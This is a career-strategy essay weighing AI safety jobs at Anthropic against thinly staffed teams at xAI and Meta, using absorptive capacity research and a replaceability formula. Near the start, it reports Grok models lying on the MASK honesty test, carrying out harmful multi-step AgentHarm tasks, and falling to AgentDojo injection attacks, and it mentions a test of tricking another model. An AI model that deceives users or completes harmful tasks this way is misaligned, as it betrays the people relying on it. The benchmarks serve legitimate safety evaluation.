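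xAI has borrowed many tests too. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) includes OpenAI's MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, and AgentHarm, which measures how often a model carries out harmful tasks that take several steps. Grok 4 carried out 14% of the AgentHarm tasks, and attackers succeeded in 2% of the AgentDojo tests. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the figures are 30% and 33%. The card for Grok 4.6, published that August, has no results for either test.

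xAI may have changed how it ran these tests, and it did publish the worse results in April. But they show that a company can adopt a test without fixing what the test finds. It can also change the test. Grok 4 lied in 43% of the questions on MASK, the honesty test in xAI's framework. xAI reports only 1.9% for Grok 4.6, but by then it had stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. That may be a sensible correction, but it means nobody can tell from the two figures how much more honest Grok became.

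People who helped create the tests seem to have brought some of them into both companies. Summer Yue, the contact for Meta's April report, co-authored both MASK and WMDP, a test of dangerous scientific knowledge. Nathaniel Li, the contact for the July report, was the first author of WMDP. Dan Hendrycks, who has advised xAI on safety, helped write four of the tests in the Grok 4 card. Anyone can use a published test, but a company may be more likely to do so if somebody there already understands it.

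### Absorptive capacity

Economists and management researchers call a company's ability to use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define this as the ability to recognise the value of new information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and they argue that it depends largely on what the company already knows. Just as someone who knows algebra learns calculus more easily, a company that does its own research can make better use of other people's.

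Cohen and Levinthal tested this idea indirectly. If companies do research partly to understand outsiders' discoveries, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. The two economists combined a survey of research managers with spending figures for 1,719 business units at 318 American manufacturing firms in 1975–77. They treated basic science as harder to apply than applied science, because its findings are less tailored to a company's needs. As expected, research spending was more strongly associated with the relevance of basic science than with the relevance of applied science.

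The study didn't measure whether the firms that spent more used more outside knowledge. Others have since done many studies of the subject. *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a review written twenty years later, describes a lot of evidence but also many different theories. None of this work is about AI safety, where a company might understand a method well and still not want to use it.

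Cohen and Levinthal also warn of "lockout". A company that neglects a fast-moving field may not recognise signs that it has become important, so the company keeps neglecting it, and catching up becomes more expensive. A company with no safety staff might dismiss research on scheming models for this reason, without anyone deciding that the research is wrong.

### Safety staff as importers

The first few safety staff at a company may be most valuable for bringing in other people's work. Cohen and Levinthal use the term "gatekeepers" for employees who track outside research and translate it into a form their colleagues can use. Shlegeris's suggestion that outsiders develop methods for a small team at a careless company relies on someone inside the company filling this role.

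Suppose other organisations publish 20 methods a year that would each prevent 10 units of harm at xAI, and that xAI would adopt 20% of them without any safety staff. If one safety hire works on importing these methods and raises the share to 50%, that hire prevents another 0.3 × 20 × 10 = 60 units of harm. A second hire who raises it to 65% prevents another 30. These percentages are invented and assume diminishing returns. xAI and Meta already had a few safety staff at the last count, so a new hire at either would probably add less than the first hire in this example.

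Importers also become more useful as others publish more. If others published 40 methods a year instead of 20, the first importer would add 120 units. Research at Anthropic and an importer's job at xAI can therefore make each other more valuable, even though a candidate can take only one of them.

A single importer may not be enough. Cohen and Levinthal note that a gatekeeper's colleagues need some background knowledge to understand what they are told. When a field changes quickly and it isn't clear which part of the company needs a discovery, several people should watch for it. There is also a lot to read. Two of the three conferences in the 2026 analysis had already accepted 999 safety papers that year. If three people divided them equally, each would have 333 to read, more than one every working day. They could skip most, but would need enough expertise to know which ones.

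New recruits also need time to learn how a company works. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a company can quickly buy absorptive capacity by hiring experts or acquiring another firm, because using outside knowledge often requires familiarity with the company's own systems and routines. The Virtue AI team worked at Meta only briefly, so its researchers had little time to learn how Meta built its agents.

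Someone hired to bring in other companies' safety research can't help much if managers already know about a safeguard and don't want it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) rated Grok's overall risk as "unacceptable", citing failures of content moderation and poor age checks. Other consumer websites have long used both protections, so xAI's failures probably weren't due to ignorance of them.

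### When does a company need no specialist?

Cohen and Levinthal accept that a company can use some outside knowledge without any expertise of its own. Safety researchers can make their work easier to use by turning it into software. xAI tested Grok 4's hacking ability with Inspect, a free tool from Britain's AI Security Institute that any competent engineer can run. Meta has a small safety team but releases such tools too, including LlamaGuard.

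An engineer can add some safeguards in an afternoon. xAI found that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its standing instructions included a short policy on what to refuse, and that it lied less when told to be honest. However, its high dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark suggests that these instructions weren't sufficient.

Other methods spread because they make a product better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to use it whether or not they employ safety staff. Delaney and colleagues named usefulness as one of three incentives for companies to do safety research, along with reputation and regulation. They expected these incentives to remain weak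 for studying how AI systems interact, designing systems that are safe from the start, and building deliberately misaligned models to experiment on. An importer who followed Schoen's advice to do what other teams wouldn't do anyway would look for methods from these three areas.

AI agents may further reduce the need for specialists. xAI asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the company's chat service. In five hours it tried 297 possible improvements and submitted seven sets of changes, three of which xAI now uses. An agent that can do this could probably install much of a published filter. Someone at the company would still have to ask for the filter, check that it withstands attacks and persuade managers to leave it on.

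## Under what assumptions does each job come out ahead?

A candidate with offers from Anthropic and xAI can compare them by estimating four quantities:

- **g**: how much more the candidate would achieve at the large team than its runner-up would in the same post
- **d**: the value of what the runner-up does elsewhere if the candidate takes that post
- **b**: the value of the candidate's work at the small team if the company uses it
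- **s**: the chance that the company does use it

The small team comes out ahead if s × b > g + d. This is the full comparison from the replaceability argument, but with the value of the work at the small team split into b, its value if used, and s, the chance that anyone uses it. For example, a filter has no effect if xAI never switches it on. If g = 10, d = 30 and b = 100, s must exceed 40%.

### How far does the threshold move?

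The break-even value of s is (g + d)/b. The table begins with the figures above, which assume the candidate would produce 100 units at the large team and the runner-up would produce 90. It then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | g | d | b | s must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 30 | 100 | 40% |
| The runner-up is as good as the candidate | 0 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
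| The runner-up is two-thirds as good | 33 | 30 | 100 | 63% |
| The large team leaves the post empty if the candidate declines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| The displaced runner-up leaves safety work | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| The displaced runner-up finds a good safety job | 10 | 60 | 100 | 70% |
| The large team hires the runner-up as well | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100% |
| The displaced runner-up takes a job that increases risk | 10 | −20 | 100 | No minimum |
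| Work at the small team is worth twice as much | 10 | 30 | 200 | 20% |
| Work at the small team is worth half as much | 10 | 30 | 50 | 80% |
| The small team would fill its two-year post after six months | 10 | 30 | 25 | 160% |

At 100% the small team can at best tie, and above 100% it loses even if management uses everything the candidate produces.

Changing several assumptions together can move the threshold from 7.5% (g = 5, d = 10, b = 200) to 186% (g = 33, d = 60, b = 50). A reasonable person could defend either set of figures, so the formula doesn't support a general rule for or against small teams. It is more useful for working out which facts a candidate should look for.

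### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

There is more evidence about the runner-up's quality than about the other assumptions, though none of it comes from AI companies' safety teams. The surveys and simulations behind the replaceability argument suggest that g is between 0 and about 50. 80,000 Hours adds that some employers leave a post empty when their top candidate declines. This case, shown in the fourth row of the table, eliminates the small team's advantage.

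Evidence from training programmes suggests that the field is becoming crowded, which probably makes d low. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a forum post, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should graduate in 2026. That is more than three times the roughly 600 technical researchers McAleese counted in September 2025. Some fellows will take part in several programmes or work on policy, but there still can't be safety research jobs for all of them. A displaced runner-up is therefore likely to displace someone else, and the chain will often end with somebody leaving the field.

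Crowding should also make runners-up better, which lowers g. Both effects favour the small team. But crowding also makes it more likely that someone else will soon take the small team's job, which lowers b.

The evidence on s, mainly from xAI and Meta, suggests that the chance varies more by project than by company. xAI installed filters for biological weapons but ignored months of warnings about sexualised images. Suppose a candidate at such a company does work worth 60 units on a filter, with a 70% chance of adoption, and work worth 40 units on changing a popular feature, with a 10% chance. The expected value is 42 + 4 = 46 units, just above the break-even value of 40. Working only on the popular feature would almost certainly be a mistake.

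The value of b is mostly a guess, because it depends on which model of team size is closest to the truth.

A high b may also come with a low s. A company that has neglected easy precautions has valuable work for a new hire, but its managers may have neglected those precautions because they don't want them. If b is 200 and s is 15%, the expected value is only 30. A small team is most promising at a company that has neglected safety for some other reason, such as rapid growth, or whose managers have recently changed their minds.

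### What does the formula leave out?

#### The importance of the company's models

A candidate who measures b as a share of one company's risk also needs to know how large that risk is. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) says Musk reportedly admitted that SpaceX can't compete with its AI rivals, even as Anthropic and Google pay billions to rent its computing power. If xAI's models pose half as much risk as Anthropic's, b falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold doubles to 80%.

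How much a company's lag in capabilities matters depends on the danger. If the greatest risk is that the most capable model escapes human control, a company that is behind matters less. But someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only a sufficiently capable model with weak filters, which need not be the best one.

#### How long the job lasts

Devin Kim worked at xAI for less than two years. By June 2026 every co-founder except Musk had left, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese article about xAI engineers who profited from SpaceX's stock market listing. A recruit who had relied on a promise from one of the departed co-founders would have lost that person's support.

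Leaving early is less of a loss if the person soon finds other useful work. Kim did, and now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal.

Some work also outlasts the person who did it. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report on Kim's lawsuit, says Kim was especially worried that Grok might encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. It isn't clear whether Kim's complaints had anything to do with xAI's filters for biological and chemical weapons. But a filter can keep working after the employee who asked for it leaves, while arguments with management usually stop having an effect.

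#### Training

80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) advises that skills and connections can matter more than direct impact at the start of a career. A junior employee achieves less at first and has more years left to use what they learn.

But if a graduate turns down the large team, the runner-up gets the training instead. Suppose two years at the large team would add 25 units to either person's later work, two years in the runner-up's alternative job would add 15, and two years at the small team would add nothing. Together, the two gain 25 + 15 = 40 units from training if the graduate joins the large team, and 25 if the graduate joins the small one. Choosing the small team therefore loses 15 units overall, which raises the threshold in the starting example from 40% to 55%. The graduate personally loses the full 25,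 though, and may reasonably care about that.

#### Limits on publishing

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, notes that restrictions differ widely between companies, and even between teams. Anthropic's interpretability team generally doesn't discuss unpublished research or collaborate with outsiders, while its alignment science team does both more often.

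If a method would be equally useful at the company that develops it and at four others, and each of those four has a 25% chance of adopting it once it is public, half of its expected benefit comes from publication. A small team that forbids publication loses that half, but such a ban barely reduces the value of an engineer who installs filters that are already public.

### Does a safety hire lend a careless company credibility?

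Some critics think safety staff can do harm simply by being there. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. The post is about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the objection also applies to companies with larger safety teams.

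A commenter replied that the company would carry on regardless. If a safety-minded candidate declined, somebody less skilled and less worried would take the job, and the company would still advertise its commitment to safety, slightly less convincingly. The commenter also thought that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so persuasive people who take the dangers seriously can gradually change their colleagues' minds.

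Ellen thinks it is a mistake to treat this as only an individual decision. One person declining a job may change nothing, she argues, but if career advisers stopped recommending these companies, a whole community would notice that something was wrong. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the organisation disagrees and that working at such a company can be the best career step for some of its readers.

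A safety hire lends the company credibility, and the reply that someone else would have done so anyway is weaker at a thinly staffed company. If a candidate argues that nobody else would take the safety job at xAI, they must also accept that nobody else would lend xAI that credibility. At Anthropic, where many respected safety researchers already work, one more hire adds hardly any credibility.

How much a safety hire helps the company's reputation depends on who the candidate is and whom the company wants to impress. Grok's downloads rose during the image scandal, so its users don't seem to choose it for its reputation for safety. Regulators, judges and business customers may care more. A company facing lawsuits would like to point to a respected new head of safety, but a recent graduate's name wouldn't help it.

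The harm from lending the company credibility, c, is subtracted from the small team's side of the formula, giving s × b − c > g + d. With the starting figures and c = 15, the threshold rises from 40% to 55%. Unlike b, this harm occurs even if the company ignores the work. The worst outcome is therefore that a well-known researcher's name appears in the company's publicity while managers reject everything the researcher proposes.

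A respected employee can also withdraw their support in public. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media in September. Employees lose that option if they sign an agreement not to criticise the company. 80,000 Hours notes that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign such agreements, which also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed.

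### Three candidates

The figures in these examples are invented, but they show how the same two offers can suit different people.

#### A recent graduate

A graduate who narrowly got into the large team is probably little better than the next applicant, so let g be 5. Let d be 20. At the small team, b might be only 40, because beginners work slowly and make mistakes that nobody there has time to catch. With the 15 units of lost training, the threshold is (5 + 20 + 15)/40 = 100%, so the graduate should normally join the large team.

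If an experienced supervisor at the small team removed the training loss and raised b to 60, the threshold would fall to 25/60, or about 42%. The graduate should therefore ask to meet their prospective supervisor, and find out how much time that person has and what happened to the last junior recruit. 80,000 Hours suggests that researchers and engineers may be able to spend part of their working time with an outside safety group. The graduate could ask for this in writing, along with permission to discuss methods with people there.

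#### An experienced engineer who builds safeguards

Thinly staffed companies are probably most attractive to someone who has already built filters or monitoring systems elsewhere, because such a person needs little training and doesn't depend on publishing. If the large team's runner-up would otherwise go into ordinary software, d might be 15. With g = 10 and b = 120, the threshold is then 25/120, or about 21%.

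80,000 Hours also guesses that securing powerful systems is useful no matter how responsible the company is, whereas the value of many other jobs depends on whether the company does good. An engineer who protects a model's weights from theft may not need to trust the chief executive's judgement on most other matters.

Before accepting, the engineer could pick a safeguard they want to build and ask who would have to approve it, how long approval would take, and whether anyone has proposed it before. If no manager can name a safeguard they would approve, even 21% is probably too optimistic. The engineer should also ask for access to the product's code and misuse records, and for a named contact on each product team.

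Applicants should make sure the job stays a safety job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles instead. A contract may not prevent a later transfer, but a written job description would at least make the change obvious.

#### A senior researcher who can negotiate

An outstanding researcher may be hard to replace at the large team, and the runner-up for a senior post probably has good alternatives. With g = 40, d = 40 and b = 100, the threshold is 80%. On these figures the researcher should not join the small team as an ordinary employee.

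Negotiation can change b as well as s. If the company lets the researcher hire five people, b might rise to 250. Even with a credibility penalty of 20, the threshold is then (40 + 40 + 20)/250 = 40%. The researcher should subtract from b the value of the work those five people would otherwise have done.

The researcher could ask for:

- a fixed number of posts, with the budget approved before they start
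- a stated amount of computing power each quarter, since OpenAI's Superalignment team never learned exactly what its promised 20% meant
- the right to delay a release for a set number of days while the team finishes its tests
- access to the chief executive or the board that doesn't depend on one manager staying
- permission to publish, and freedom to criticise the company after leaving

A researcher who would lose a fortune in shares by resigning also has a strong reason to find the company's behaviour acceptable. 字母榜 reports that SpaceX's listing made more than 4,400 current and former employees millionaires on paper. The researcher could ask for more cash and less equity, or for shares they keep if they leave early.

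### Who rejects the comparison?

80,000 Hours now considers replaceability "too hard to model" to be an important factor in most decisions. It made this point in response to people who excuse harmful work by saying somebody else would do it. High salaries and fast hiring at AI companies suggest that they are short of talent, so an additional candidate probably increases the total work done.

If the same reasoning applies to useful work, the candidate should compare their whole output in each job and ignore the runner-up. In the starting example, the small team would then have to beat 100 units instead of 40, which it couldn't. The organisation's rule of thumb also favours companies that acknowledge catastrophic risks and have teams working on them, which counted against Meta in 2024.

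#### Joe Rogero

Joe Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. When software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier AI company, he always says no. He explains why in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025).

He believes that none of these companies is on course to make superhuman AI safe, and that most of their safety work either helps them build more powerful models or gives them an excuse to do so. For example, training with human feedback made chatbots easier to sell, and companies can use tests of dangerous abilities as targets for improving their models. If he is right, b can be negative, in which case a company that eagerly adopts the work makes matters worse.

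Rogero also doubts that insiders can do much in other ways. A newcomer is unlikely to see the most sensitive information, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company will keep them away from sensitive projects afterwards. He thinks anyone good enough for a company to hire is probably good enough to do research elsewhere. He recommends working in policy and technical governance, or at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

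One reader asked how a company would make its models safe if it had no alignment researchers. Rogero answered that its other staff could use a good manual if outsiders wrote one. That may be true of software that any engineer can install, but research on absorptive capacity suggests that companies struggle to use knowledge in fields where they have no expertise. In a later comment, Rogero said that he supports many kinds of alignment work, though he expects most of them to fail.

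His advice depends heavily on how likely the companies are to succeed. Another reader argued that if the companies had even a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence, raising it to 20.01% would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. Someone replied that this person might also speed up the company and leave researchers elsewhere with less time. Neither had evidence about which effect would be larger.

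#### Joe Carlsmith

Carlsmith shares much of Rogero's alarm but joined Anthropic anyway. He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might be the company responsible. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He would support a well-designed global effort to stop anyone from building it until people understand it much better.

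He accepted the job mainly for the work itself. He thought his background suited him unusually well to helping design Claude's character, and he wanted to see how his ideas about alignment would work in practice. He gave some weight to the objection that the greatest danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, so writing better instructions won't help much. But he thought that even an obedient model could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were poor, and that their content would probably matter in ways he couldn't foresee.

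The formula doesn't fit this reasoning well because it compares employers, while Carlsmith was choosing a specific task. He did consider whether Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety, which he called a real concern because it could encourage groupthink and leave other organisations short of talent. But he thought his particular opportunity was notably better at Anthropic, and he saw a benefit in having more colleagues with similar interests.

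Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He doesn't think that question settles whether someone should work there, because one employee's work can be good even if the company's overall effect is bad. He knows several safety-focused people at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he thinks they are right to work there. The same reasoning could justify a job at xAI if the person's own work did enough good.

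He negotiated before he joined. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He published his doubts partly so that people wouldn't read his move as a full endorsement of the company.

Carlsmith was less strict about money. A reader asked why someone who would help shape Claude was comfortable owning shares in the company that sells it. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the equity for the time being, partly so that he could donate some of it and partly for his own security and freedom. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought that friends and colleagues distort people's judgement far more than shares do. If so, a safety researcher who refuses equity but spends all their time with colleagues is still exposed to the larger source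 of bias.

In March 2026 Carlsmith was still at Anthropic and had helped write Claude's constitution, as he told an audience at Yale Law School (Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). When he joined, he said that he would regard serious limits on his public writing as a strong reason to leave, but that if he did leave, it would most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.
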